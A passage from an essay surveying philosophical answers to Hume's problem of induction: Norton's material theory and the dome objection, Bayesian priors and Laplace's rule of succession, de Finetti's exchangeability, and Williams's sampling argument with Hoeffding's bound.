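A licensing fact can be powerful. Suppose we know only that a sequence begins 1, 3, 5, 7. Nothing follows about the next number, since these might be the page numbers on the right-hand side of a book or the balls drawn in a lottery. But Galileo held that a falling body covers distances in these ratios in successive equal intervals of time, *whatever interval we use*. If we double the interval, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7 and 9 + 11, or 4, 12 and 20, which are again in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5. Norton reports that the only laws of fall with this feature are those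 on which the total distance grows as some power *p* of the time. The distance covered in the *t*-th interval is then proportional to

*t*<sup>*p*</sup> − (*t* − 1)<sup>*p*</sup>.

The second distance is 2<sup>*p*</sup> − 1 times the first. If it is three times the first, *p* must be 2, and the formula gives 2*t* − 1, the odd numbers. Two measurements are enough to fix the whole law if the fact about intervals is true.

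The general argument for the theory starts from the fact that the conclusion of an inductive inference excludes some possibilities that its premises allow, so the inference would go wrong in some possible circumstances. Whether the actual circumstances are favourable is a matter of fact, and Norton holds that this fact licenses the inference. He finds no single fact that licenses every inference, not even the uniformity of nature. Hume's dilemma was about how to justify a universal rule, so Norton concludes that the problem does not arise if there are no such rules.

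### Must anyone know the licensing fact?

Curie knew Haüy's Principle. Would her inference have given her knowledge if the principle had been true but she had never heard of it? Ruth Weintraub raised a similar question about bismuth. If bismuth is an element but we have good reason to think it isn't, or have no opinion, our samples don't seem to justify us in believing that all bismuth melts at 271°C. Norton agrees that we could not justify the conclusion, but says this is no objection because his theory is about which facts support which claims, not what people are justified in believing. He also rejects de Grefte's argument that the theory commits him to externalism, since people may well be aware of the facts that license their inferences.

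This protects the theory but leaves open whether it explains anyone's knowledge. If the licensing fact only has to be true, the theory, like simple reliabilism, has trouble with people who are right but have no idea why. If people have to know the fact, they must have learned it, presumably by another inference that needed its own licence.

Thomas Kelly pressed this second point in 2010. Just before someone first gains any inductive knowledge, they know only what they have observed and what follows from it. To gain inductive knowledge, they need to know a licensing fact that goes beyond their observations, and they can't yet know any. John Worrall similarly objected that there must have been a first generalisation, and asked what licensed it.

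Norton answers that scientists can provisionally suppose a licensing fact, draw conclusions with its help, and later look for independent evidence for it. If they find none, they must give up the conclusions. Results in different fields support one another, so the evidence does not have to come from ever more general facts. In a lecture in the winter of 1862–63, Hermann Helmholtz defended the conservation of energy by going through falling weights, springs, steam engines, chemical reactions and electric currents, each supported by its own experiments. Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² later connected the conservation of energy with the conservation of mass, so evidence for one became evidence for the other.

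This network contains circles, but Norton thinks a circle is harmful only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves the matter undecided. Salmon's examples leave the matter undecided, because induction and counter-induction can each support themselves. Norton argues that rival theories in science rarely stay equally well supported for long, because a new result that supports one usually counts against the others.

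This describes a mature science convincingly, but it is less clear that it answers Kelly. Later evidence for a supposition supports it only with the help of other licensing facts, which at first are also suppositions. If these suppositions are false, the network may still remain coherent for a long time. If they are true, the network may lead to knowledge, but then the first people to learn anything by induction had to guess correctly before they had evidence. Norton declines to speculate about such people and says that his theory need not explain how they thought. That is reasonable for a theory of evidence, but it leaves the question about knowledge to reliabilists and their rivals.

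### The dome

Another objection is that some good inductions seem to have no licensing fact at all. It uses an example that Norton himself invented. A tiny ball rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has fallen by (2/3*g*)*r*<sup>3/2</sup>, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With this shape, the ball's acceleration at *r* is √*r*, which is zero at the top. So Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there for ever. But they also allow it to stay there until any time *T* and then start moving by itself, with

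*r* = (*t* − *T*)<sup>4</sup>/144

from then on. The acceleration is then (*t* − *T*)²/12, which is exactly √*r*. Newton's laws do not determine *T* or the direction in which the ball goes, and they give no probabilities for either.

Dawid (2015), in *Turning Norton's Dome Against Material Induction*, uses Norton's dome to argue against his own theory of material induction. Suppose we repeat the experiment many times and the ball always starts to move after 16.8 seconds. It seems reasonable to expect the same next time. But the only background facts are those of the Newtonian model, which gives no reason to expect 16.8 seconds or any other time.

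William Peden discusses Norton's replies in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*. If we come to suspect that the Newtonian model is incomplete, a better theory will provide the licence. If we remain certain that it is complete, Norton says, we have no reason to expect 16.8 seconds again, just as a gambler who is certain that a roulette wheel is fair should not expect black even after thousands of blacks in a row. Peden objects that the gambler knows the probabilities and that the spins are independent, whereas the dome model specifies neither. He also argues that the results are not evidence against the model, since it does not make this pattern any less likely than another.

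Peden tries to rescue Norton's theory with a fact about sampling. If the number of trials is finite, over 99 per cent of the possible sets of 20,000 trials match the whole population to within one percentage point. This gives us a reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that our 20,000 trials are typical. Peden counts this as a local fact, because we know only from experience that there are finitely many trials and at least 20,000 of them. But the sampling fact would apply equally to almost any large sample from a finite population, so it is hard to see what makes it local. If it can justify the inference about the dome, Norton's theory comes very close to allowing a general rule.

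Norton's first reply seems more promising. Most people who saw the ball wait 16.8 seconds every time would think that something was making it do so. But they would be relying on an expectation that such regularities have causes, which isn't a fact about domes either.

Perhaps we should not worry about an object that can't exist. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (Gyenis 2025) uses Norton's own account of possibility to distinguish physical from empirical possibility. Philosophers usually call a situation physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of some theory. For Norton, a situation is *empirically* possible only if our actual evidence gives it some positive support. A completely empty universe is consistent with the laws of every fundamental theory since the seventeenth century, but no evidence could support it, because any evidence shows that something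 exists. Similarly, the ball's spontaneous motion is consistent with Newton's laws, but our evidence shows that there are no point-sized masses and no surfaces that can exert unlimited force. Gyenis allows that the motion is possible *given* the hypothesis that such a dome exists, but this is a very weak sort of possibility, since the evidence compels us to reject that hypothesis.

This makes it easier to set aside intuitions about the dome, but not the objection behind it. Peden points out that real scientists often have models from which they can learn what can happen but little about what will. In one economic model, for example, a small open economy can't control both its exchange rate and its domestic monetary conditions while letting capital move freely. The model does not predict which of the three a government will give up.

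Norton's notion of possibility also differs from the open possibilities in Bacon's puzzle. For a person with no evidence, every possibility is open, but nothing is possible yet in Norton's sense. A fluke among unseen emeralds is therefore not empirically possible until something supports it. The same is true of a law, so this doesn't help anyone who wants to know the law.

Gyenis's example from quantum mechanics bears more directly on flukes. Someone sees their partner asleep in bed, and quantum mechanics assigns a tiny probability to the partner's levitating above it two seconds later. Gyenis holds that our evidence compels us to conclude that this won't happen, even though it is consistent with the theory. If a small enough probability is sufficient for that conclusion, we should also conclude that a fair coin won't land heads on every one of a great many flips. But every other exact sequence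 of that length is just as improbable, and one of the sequences has to occur.

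## Bayesian answers that start from a prior

The person with the bag of coins could calculate the probability that their coin was double-headed because they knew what was in the bag, but nobody who studies emeralds begins with a fact like that. Bayesians think that people who learn from samples must still start with probabilities for their hypotheses, and should then revise them by a fixed rule. They are named after the clergyman Thomas Bayes, who worked out some of his results between 1746 and 1749. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, suggests that Bayes may have been answering Hume's *Enquiry*, published in 1748.

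### How data change the odds

The rule is to *condition* on the data. A person's new credence in a hypothesis should equal the credence they previously had in it on the supposition that the data would turn out this way. For two rival hypotheses, this means that

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data on the first hypothesis ÷ probability of the data on the second).

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the *Bayes factor*. If the first hypothesis is a law that all emeralds are green, it gives any run of green emeralds a probability of 1.

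Applying the formula to a hypothesis about a chance takes one more step, because the formula needs credences, and the claim that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads is about the coin. The mathematics of probability allows a person to be certain that the chance is 0.6 while having a credence of 0.1 in heads, but the Principal Principle rules this out. It requires someone who supposes that the chance of heads is 0.6, and has no other information about how the flips turn out, to give a particular sequence with 60 heads in 100 flips a credence of 0.6<sup>60</sup> × 0.4<sup>40</sup>. Without some connection of this kind between chances and credences, observing flips could not teach anyone anything about a chance.

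As calculated earlier, 60 heads in 100 tosses favour a chance of 0.6 over a chance of 0.5 by about 7.5 to 1. Someone who thought these two hypotheses equally probable should now have a credence of 0.88 in the 0.6 hypothesis. Someone who began with a credence of 0.1 in it should now have about 0.45.

Sometimes a person has good grounds for their prior probabilities. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, discuss a 1932 example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. A certain primrose has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes picked at random lie on different pairs with probability 11/12. If they do, each seedling from a suitable cross has an even chance of being a "cross-over", with a new combination of traits. If they lie on the same pair, the chance can be anything up to 1/2, and Haldane spread the remaining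 1/12 evenly over that range. When 160 of 400 seedlings are cross-overs, the probability that the genes lie on different pairs falls from about 0.92 to 0.028.

This is a convincing piece of reasoning, but biologists had to learn about the primrose's chromosomes from earlier samples.

### The rule of succession

In 1774 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered someone who has no such knowledge. Suppose that each emerald has the same unknown chance *p* of being green, independently of the others, and that the person spreads their credence evenly over all values of *p* from 0 to 1. For a given *p*, the probability that the first *n* emeralds are all green is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. The average over all values of *p* is

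∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *p*<sup>*n*</sup> d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

The probability that the first *n* + 1 are all green is likewise 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next emerald is green after *n* green ones:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This is the *rule of succession*. After 100 green emeralds it gives 101/102, or about 0.99. The same division gives the probability that the next *m* emeralds are all green:

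(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

An even spread over chances makes every number of green emeralds equally probable. With two emeralds, the probabilities of no greens, one green and two greens are each 1/3. Only one sequence gives two greens, but two sequences give one green, so each of those has probability 1/6. If the first emerald is green, the second is therefore twice as likely to be green as blue. Making all sequences equally probable would instead prevent any learning.

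In *On the Relation between Induction and Probability* (1918), the English philosopher C. D. Broad found that the rule doesn't depend on there being an unknown chance. He imagined drawing counters from a bag without putting them back, with every number of white counters equally probable at the start, and got the same formulas. They therefore apply to a fixed stock of 1,000 emeralds. If the first 100 are green, the probability that the other 900 are all green is 101/1,001, or about 0.10.

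Laplace applied the rule to the sun. Taking history to have lasted 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. People have often mocked this figure, but it was only for a person who knows nothing except that the sun has risen every day so far. Laplace added at once that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs days and seasons.

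### Why laws end up with no probability

The rule gives much lower probabilities for long runs. The probability that the sun will rise every day for another 4,000 years is only 0.56. After someone has seen *n* green emeralds, the probability of an exception among the next *n* + 1 is 1/2, however large *n* is. The probability that all further emeralds are green falls toward 0 as their number grows, so it is 0 if the series is endless.

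Broad thought this meant that probability alone could not justify laws. The crows anyone has observed are a tiny fraction of all past, present and future crows, so even if they were a fair selection, the probability that all crows are black would be extremely small. They are not a fair selection, because nobody can observe future crows and observers reach only some places. Broad showed that this lowers the probability further. If 500 of the 1,000 emeralds are somewhere the person could never have looked, the probability that all 1,000 are green is at most (101/501) × (1/501), or about 1 in 2,500. Broad (1920) concluded in *The Relation between Induction and Probability* that induction needs some further proposition about nature if it is to be more than lucky guessing.

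The difficulty reappeared in Carnap's work. In the early 1950s Carnap described a whole range of inductive methods. If there are *t* possible types, and *N*<sub>*i*</sub> of the *N* cases observed so far were of type *i*, the probability that the next one will be of that type is

(*N*<sub>*i*</sub> + *k*)/(*N* + *kt*),

where *k* is a positive number. With two types and *k* = 1 this is the rule of succession. With *k* = 100, a person who has seen 100 green emeralds gives the next one a probability of only 2/3 of being green. As Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, explain, all these methods give laws about endless series a probability of 0, and critics held this against Carnap. Carnap's own view was that scientists can do without probable laws, since what they need for practical purposes is confidence about the next few cases.

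Popper drew a more radical conclusion, that science does not aim at probable theories. A theory with a lot of content rules out a lot, which makes it improbable. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) sets out another of Popper's objections. If two hypotheses both entail the data, the Bayes factor is 1 and the data leave their relative odds unchanged. So no number of white swans seen in Raleigh will favour "all swans are white" over "all swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are white". Popper called this "shattering". A Bayesian should accept it, because it is Goodman's riddle again, and a preference for the first hypothesis has to come from the prior.

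The second objection is from Popper and David Miller. They split a hypothesis into the part that follows from the data and a remainder, the claim "either the hypothesis is true or the data are false", and proved that the data always lower the probability of the remainder. They inferred that none of the support the data give the hypothesis is inductive. For the coin from the bag, the probability that "either the coin is double-headed or the first flip lands tails" falls from 3/4 to 2/3 when the first flip lands heads. But the probability that the second flip lands heads rises from 3/4 to 5/6. The first flip does not entail anything about the second, so the person has become more confident about something unobserved, which is all that induction was supposed to provide.

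### Giving the law a prior probability

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, thought that Laplace's calculation had gone wrong at the start. According to Jeffreys, the low probability it gave to long runs "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". Between 1919 and 1923 he and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch published three papers proposing to give some prior probability to the law itself.

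Zabell's explanation of why this is reasonable seems decisive. An even spread over chances gives the single value *p* = 1 zero probability, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance. Someone who adopts it is certain from the outset that there will eventually be an exception, so it is not surprising that observing green emeralds doesn't change their mind.

Suppose instead that the law has a prior probability *c*, and that the rest, 1 − *c*, is spread evenly over the chances. The law gives a run of *n* greens a probability of 1, and the even spread gives it 1/(*n* + 1). The Bayes factor is therefore *n* + 1, and the law's probability after *n* greens is

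*c*(*n* + 1)/(*cn* + 1).

If *c* is 0.01, this probability is 0.505 after 100 green emeralds and about 0.91 after 1,000. If *c* is 1/2, it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the same fraction Laplace gave for the *next* case.

The table compares the two priors after 100 green emeralds.

| Number of further emeralds | Probability that all are green, with an even spread only | Probability that all are green, with 0.01 on the law |
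|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 101 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.51 |

In the calculation for 900 emeralds, the probability is 0.505 that a law makes all 1,000 emeralds green, 0.05 that they are all green without a law, and 0.445 that some are blue. The probability of a fluke, in which all are green without a law, is therefore not negligible here, whereas it was for the coin from the bag.

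Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that Jeffreys solved the arithmetic of induction but not the logic, because the data cannot determine the law's prior probability. Costa is right, and Zabell's point shows only that giving the law a prior probability of zero is also a choice, and a more dogmatic one.

Jeffreys did propose a general principle for choosing priors. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) quotes his *simplicity postulate*, that simpler laws have greater prior probabilities. If there are infinitely many possible laws, some ordering of this kind is unavoidable, because they cannot all have the same positive probability without the total exceeding 1. But what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary used to state the laws, so the postulate does not help anyone who doubts whether "green" is simpler than "grue".

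The prior probability has to go to the claim that *every* case agrees, not to a claim about long-run frequency. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that a series can begin with ten irregular cases and be uniform ever after, in which case the long-run frequency is 1 although the law is false.

### What the law is competing with

The even spread also strongly affects how fast a person learns. Suppose the person thinks that if there is no law, each emerald is green or blue at random with equal chances. A run of *n* greens then has a probability of 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> without a law, and the Bayes factor is 2<sup>*n*</sup> instead of *n* + 1. Ten green emeralds then support the law about as strongly as 1,000 do under the even spread. If the person instead thinks that without a law each emerald has a 0.99 chance of being green, the first 100 greens are only weak evidence for the law.

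| If there is no law | Law's probability after 10 greens | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each emerald has an even chance of being green | 0.91 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| All chances of being green are equally probable | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Each emerald has a 0.99 chance of being green | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.996 |

In all these cases the law has a prior probability of 0.01. The results differ because the rival hypotheses give a long green run different probabilities. Random colours make it extremely unlikely. A 0.99 chance of green makes 100 greens unsurprising but 1,000 greens very unlikely. The even spread is hard to rule out completely because it includes chances as close to 1 as one likes.

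A person therefore needs opinions about both the law and how the world might be if the law were false. In Bacon's example and the bag of coins, the alternative to a law is randomness, which partly explains why small samples seem so persuasive there. Someone who takes near-laws seriously, such as "emeralds are green unless they contain a rare impurity", should be much slower to believe the law.

### De Finetti: opinions in place of chances

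The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti denied that objective chances exist. He therefore had to explain why statisticians who talk about a coin's unknown chance of landing heads reason so well, and he did so with a theorem he proved around 1930.

The theorem is about people whose credences are *exchangeable*, which means that the order of the outcomes doesn't affect the probability they give a sequence. For three emeralds, such a person gives green-green-blue, green-blue-green and blue-green-green the same probability. A person can have exchangeable credences without having any opinion about chances.

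De Finetti's *representation theorem* concerns an endless series of outcomes. If a person's credences about the series are exchangeable, they are certain that the frequency of greens settles down to some value in the long run. Their credences are also exactly those of someone who believes that each emerald has the same unknown chance *p* of being green, independently of the others, and who has some spread of credence *μ* over the values of *p*. As a formula, the probability of *k* greens among *n* emeralds is

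∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> [*n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup> d*μ*(*p*).

In this sense, opinions can replace chances. We can read *p* as the long-run frequency and *μ* as the person's opinion about it. A follower of de Finetti can use all the formulas above without believing in chances or relying on the Principal Principle.

For a finite series, the theorem holds only approximately. If a person draws both balls from a box containing one red ball and one black, red-black and black-red are equally probable, so the person's credences are exchangeable. But independent draws with an unknown chance of red could not guarantee one ball of each colour. The person is uncertain about draws from a box, not about a chance. The two models give nearly the same probabilities when the observed cases are a small part of a long exchangeable series. A result by Persi Diaconis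 and David Freedman implies that for the first 10 of 1,000 emeralds, they differ by at most 0.04 in a standard measure of distance between probabilities.

Zabell considers this a solution to Hume's problem. If people regard past and future cases as exchangeable, then to be consistent they must expect future frequencies to resemble past ones, and a long enough sample will outweigh most differences between their priors. But someone who gives every sequence of colours the same probability also has exchangeable credences, and they never learn from the sample because their *μ* puts all its weight on *p* = 1/2. Exchangeable credences can even make a colour less likely after it is observed, as when someone who knows that exactly half of 100 emeralds are green sees a green one.

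Exchangeability is also a strong opinion. A believer in grue who has arranged to look at emeralds 1 to 100 thinks green is much more probable for those than for emerald 101. Their credences about green are therefore not exchangeable, but they can be as consistent as anyone else's. De Finetti would agree, since he saw exchangeability as a person's judgement about a particular series, not a requirement of reason.

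A believer in objective chances will say that de Finetti gets the explanation backwards. We don't care about the order of coin flips because we think that every flip has the same chance of landing heads and that the flips don't influence one another. If we learned that a magnet was switched on halfway through, we would start to care. On de Finetti's view, the woman who flips a coin repeatedly to find out whether it is fair can form firm expectations about future flips, but there is no further fact about the coin for her to know. This is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that a coin has a chance of landing heads even if somebody flips it once and then melts it down.

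### Howson and Huemer on where the assumption enters

Everyone who learned anything in these examples started with a suitable prior. According to Henderson, Colin Howson took this to be the correct answer to Hume, or at least as much of one as we can have. Howson wrote in 2000 that inductive reasoning is justified insofar as it is sound reasoning from "appropriate premises". Conditioning works like valid inference in deductive logic. It leads from a prior and some data to a conclusion, but it does not supply the prior, just as logic does not supply an argument's premises. Henderson suggests that this clarifies what Hume might have meant by saying that induction relies on the uniformity of nature.

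Costa is more optimistic and thinks the problem disappears once we see probability as an extension of logic. On this view, which comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, we need only show that expecting the sun to rise is the most consistent attitude given our information. But someone who never learns can also have perfectly consistent credences, so consistency alone cannot favour expecting a sunrise. Howson's more modest claim is easier to defend.

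Michael Huemer argues in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning* that the need for a prior refutes empiricism, which he defines as the view that only observation can justify substantive claims about the world. The probability of a hypothesis after some data depends on its prior probability and on how probable the data are if it is true and if it is false. Any support these probabilities get from earlier observations depends on further probabilities in the same way. Since the series of earlier observations must end, some probabilities must be justified without observation.

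Reliabilists hold that we can use a good method without first defending it, but Huemer's argument concerns the probabilities of ordinary matters, such as whether the hundredth shamrock will be green, not the defence of a method. A reliabilist can still say that our starting credences are good because they suit the world, but Huemer replies that this is a theory of innate justified belief, which is not empiricism.

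Huemer shows that the simplest rule that might replace a prior, expecting unobserved cases to match the observed frequency, leads to contradictions. Suppose that two of three observed shamrocks were green and one was brown, and we want the probability that the next two are both green. If we apply the rule to one shamrock at a time, the first has a 2/3 probability of being green, and if it is green, the frequency rises to 3/4, so the answer is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. If we apply the rule to pairs, the answer is 1/3, because only one of the three pairs we can form from the observed shamrocks is green throughout.

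Many Bayesians accept the need for a prior and allow any consistent one. Huemer thinks that this amounts to scepticism. People's opinions tend to converge as data accumulate, but we only ever have a limited amount of data, and for any such amount and any conclusion, some prior leads to that conclusion. After 100 heads, someone who started with odds of 1 to 2<sup>100</sup> that the coin from the bag was double-headed would be undecided. Someone could also start with credences that, given all our chemical evidence, lead them to conclude that water consists of sodium and uranium. On the permissive view, we could not call that person unreasonable.

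Huemer's remedy does not require a single correct prior. If reasonable priors for a hypothesis range from 0.1 to 0.9, a Bayes factor of 100 in its favor gives posterior probabilities between 0.917 and 0.999. This would explain why we have clearer opinions about how probable evolution is now than about how probable it was before any evidence.

The remedy is less helpful when reasonable priors can be very small. Suppose that reasonable priors for the law about emeralds run from 0.0001 to 0.5, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the possible chances. After 100 green emeralds, the law's probability can be anything from 0.01 to 0.99. After a million, it is at least 0.99. So someone who could defend only this wide range would need an enormous sample to be confident in the law. Huemer admits that nobody has worked out which ranges are reasonable, but finds this much easier to believe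 than that nobody has good grounds for thinking that water contains hydrogen. The comparison is fair, and it gives us a reason to think that good priors exist, but it doesn't help us find them.

### Probabilities without a warrant

Norton rejects the assumption that a person must have a prior. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he accepts that Bayesian methods work very well where facts about the subject support the probabilities, as the facts about chromosomes did for Haldane. Where there are no such facts, he thinks that assigning probabilities leads to conclusions that nothing supports.

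One of Norton's examples is Peter van Inwagen's argument about why anything exists. Only one possible world contains nothing, while infinitely many contain something. If we spread our probability roughly evenly over all of them, the empty world gets a probability of 0, so it seems that there was bound to be something. Another example is the "doomsday argument". Suppose that the world has lasted *t* years, and that if it lasts *T* years in all, the present is equally likely to be any of them. The probability of finding ourselves at year *t* is then 1/*T*, which is ten times higher if the world ends now than if it lasts 10*t* years. If those two lifetimes were equally probable to begin with, the shorter one is now ten times as probable as the longer one. Norton thinks that the mere age of the world cannot support such a dramatic conclusion.

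The same complaint applies to the rule of succession. Someone who has seen one emerald, a green one, gets a probability of 2/3 that the next one is green. That the number is 2/3 rather than 0.6 or 0.95 is due entirely to the decision to spread credence evenly, not to anything about emeralds.

Norton also objects to treating priors as personal opinion, because how strongly the fossil record supports evolution should not depend on what anyone believes. He thinks the premises of arguments that rational credences must obey the rules of probability always include something at least as strong as the conclusion.

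Bayesians can accept much of this by agreeing that a prior is good only if it reflects facts about the subject. Their position is then close to Norton's, except that the facts that license an inference are reflected in the prior. But Norton's view implies that someone with no relevant facts should have no probabilities, and a Bayesian who starts without probabilities has no way to acquire them.

### The rule of succession without a prior

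Martin and colleagues try to let people in this position learn, using a method that measures *possibility* instead of probability. They consider repeated independent trials with the same unknown chance of success. To find how possible a particular value of the chance is, we assume it is the true value and calculate the probability of getting a result that fits it no better than the actual result does. A result's fit with a value is the probability of the result given that value, divided by the highest probability that any value gives the result.

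After ten successes in ten trials, a chance of 1 has a possibility of 1, and values below about 0.73 have a possibility of less than 0.05. The possibility of a range is the highest possibility of any value in it, so the hypothesis that the chance is between 0.7 and 0.9 has a possibility of about 0.42. The degree of belief in a hypothesis is 1 minus the possibility of its denial. Because possibilities are not added together, combining many values that each fit the data poorly cannot produce strong support for a hypothesis.

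The method also gives an estimate of the chance that takes the remaining uncertainty into account. When every trial succeeds, this estimate lies between Laplace's (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and the slightly higher (*n* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which follows from a different prior that Jeffreys recommended. After ten successes, these are 0.917 and 0.955. The three estimates are close, so the main advantage of the new one is that it doesn't require choosing between priors.

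The new method does little to support belief in laws. However many trials have succeeded, chances slightly below 1 remain fully possible, so the degree of belief in the law that the chance is exactly 1 is always 0. This is still an improvement on Laplace's even spread, which makes an eventual exception certain. As long as every trial succeeds, the new method also gives a degree of belief of 0 to the law's being false, so it leaves the question open.

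Martin and colleagues say that evidence is meaningful only within a model, and their model assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance stays the same from trial to trial. They also think it is unrealistic to assume no prior knowledge at all, and are working on ways to include what people already know.

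## Arguments from the mathematics of sampling

The American philosopher Donald Williams thought that people could learn from a sample without starting from a prior. In *The Ground of Induction* (1947), he argued that most large samples from any population closely match it, so the sample we have probably does too. He thought this arithmetic was enough to answer Hume's skepticism about induction. David Stove defended the argument in *The Rationality of Induction* (1986). Millican noticed that Hume never looked for a priori arguments that a conclusion is *probable*, which is the kind of argument Williams offered.

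### Most large samples match

Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 emeralds are green. About 97 per cent of the roughly 6 × 10<sup>139</sup> possible sets of 100 emeralds contain between 40 and 60 green ones, so the share of greens in these sets is within 0.1 of the share in the population. An even split is the least favourable case, as Peden points out in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, and the proportion of sets that match the population this closely has a lower limit that does not depend on the population's size.

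Matching works in both directions, so a population matches most of its large samples. Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, explain how Williams used this. Observing 1,000 ravens is like drawing one set from a barrel that contains every possible set of 1,000 ravens. Since nearly all the sets match the raven population, the one we drew probably does.

The mathematics goes back to Jacob Bernoulli's law of large numbers, published in 1713. The law concerns independent trials with a constant chance *p* of success. Let *f* be the observed frequency of successes in *n* trials. For any margin *e* above zero, the probability that *f* differs from *p* by *e* or more approaches 0 as *n* grows.

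Bernoulli's law does not specify how many trials are enough, but an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 does:

P(|*f* − *p*| ≥ *e*) ≤ 2exp(−2*ne*²).

The chance *p* does not appear on the right, so the bound is the same for every coin. Suppose we want a margin of 0.05 and will accept a 5 per cent risk of missing by that much or more. We need 2exp(−0.005*n*) to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln(40)/0.005, or about 737.8. So 738 trials are enough, whatever the chance. The bound is cautious, since 738 flips of a fair coin miss by 0.05 or more only about 0.7 per cent of the time. Precision is expensive because the margin is squared:

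| Margin | Trials for a 5 per cent risk | Trials for a 1 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Hoeffding showed that the bound also holds for sampling without replacement from a finite population, if every set of *n* members is equally likely to be drawn.

### From most samples to this one

Williams's argument needs a step from "95 per cent of samples match" to "this one matches with probability 0.95". Philosophers call this *direct inference*. If 99 of the 100 balls in a barrel are red and you are about to take one, it seems right to have a credence of 0.99 that it will be red. Williams saw this as a natural extension of deductive logic. If all the balls are red, it follows that yours will be, and if none are, that it won't be. Proportions in between partially support the conclusion that yours will be red.

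The step is not safe in every case. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* describes an urn with 999 white balls in one compartment and one black ball in another. A woman knows this, and knows she is about to draw from the compartment with the black ball. Although 99.9 per cent of the balls in the urn are white and her ball is in the urn, she should expect a black one.

Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1935 that we should use the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. For the woman, that is the compartment and not the urn. But the philosopher Jon Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, shows that this rule conflicts with ordinary Bayesianism. Suppose that 17 per cent of 21-year-olds get a cough in the next year, and 97 per cent of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Cheesewright is 21. The rule gives these probabilities that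 he will get a cough:

- 0.17, if we do not know whether he has tuberculosis.
- 0.97, if we learn that he has it.
- 0.17, if we learn that he does not, because we have no separate statistics for 21-year-olds without tuberculosis.

If all three come from one prior, the first must be an average of the other two, weighted by the probability that he has tuberculosis, which is possible only if that probability is zero. The third figure should presumably be a little below 0.17, but we can't tell from the statistics how far below, and picking a number would again require a prior. Jon Williamson keeps direct inference and defends a non-standard Bayesianism that can accommodate it.

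### Samples from convenient places

We don't draw emeralds or ravens at random from the whole population, because we observe only the ones we can reach and none from the future. Broad had already made this complaint about crows. Several critics of Williams and Stove therefore objected that we may trust a sample only if we know that every other sample was equally likely. Marcus Giaquinto imagines that many ravens are not black, but live in remote regions and look like other birds. Our sample would then probably mislead us even though most possible samples would not. Another critic, M. B. Brown, added that any evidence that our sampling is fair would itself be inductive, which raises Hume's problem of circularity again.

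Campbell and Franklin reply that we only need to have no reason to think a sample is biased, and don't need to know that it is unbiased. Suppose a dog will fetch a ball from the barrel with 99 red balls. If we know that someone has trained the dog to avoid red, we should not expect a red ball. But the possibility of such training is no reason for doubt, since someone could equally have trained the dog to avoid any other colour. Williams called the demand for a sample known to be unbiased "extortionate and self-contradictory", because to know that a sample matches the population we would already have to know the population.

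This explains much of scientific practice. A farmer comparing two varieties of seed should assign them to plots at random, because one part of the field may be more fertile than another. The varieties may also have come in packets of different colours, but nobody randomises for that. Pollsters sample different suburbs because they have found that votes vary between suburbs, whereas a chemist measuring the specific gravity of a new substance has no reason to repeat the measurement in several countries.

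But what we know about soil, suburbs and chemical substances comes from earlier samples. Campbell and Franklin do not think that the first samples needed support from such knowledge, and they argue that randomising would not have provided a different kind of support. Someone who has chosen a sample at random reasons that most large random samches match the population, so this one probably does. Someone who has not randomised draws the same conclusion from the premise that most large samples match. Since the two arguments have the same form, it is hard to see how only one of them could be good.

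However, the urn example shows that two direct inferences can have the same form but differ in quality, so the comparison does not settle the matter. Randomising also adds information about how the sample was chosen. If someone picks 738 ravens by lottery, the chance that the sample proportion differs from the population proportion by 0.05 or more is at most 5 per cent. If they pick the nearest 738, they know only that few of the possible samples differ by that much. Peden warns against treating these as the same, since a biased method might never produce a matching sample even if almost every possible sample matches.

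The objection about the future is weaker than it looks. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism* answers it with a tube of 100 white balls in single file. Someone picks one ball at random and paints it black. You will take the ball at one particular end. Although you know exactly which ball you will get, the probability that it is white is still 0.99, because the black ball's position was random. Similarly, we could know that our sample will contain only the earliest days of a long period and still be right to think that it probably matches the whole, if chance had settled which samples match. The difficulty is that we know the black ball was chosen at random, but we don't know that chance settled which samples of days match.

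### The demon on planet Yog

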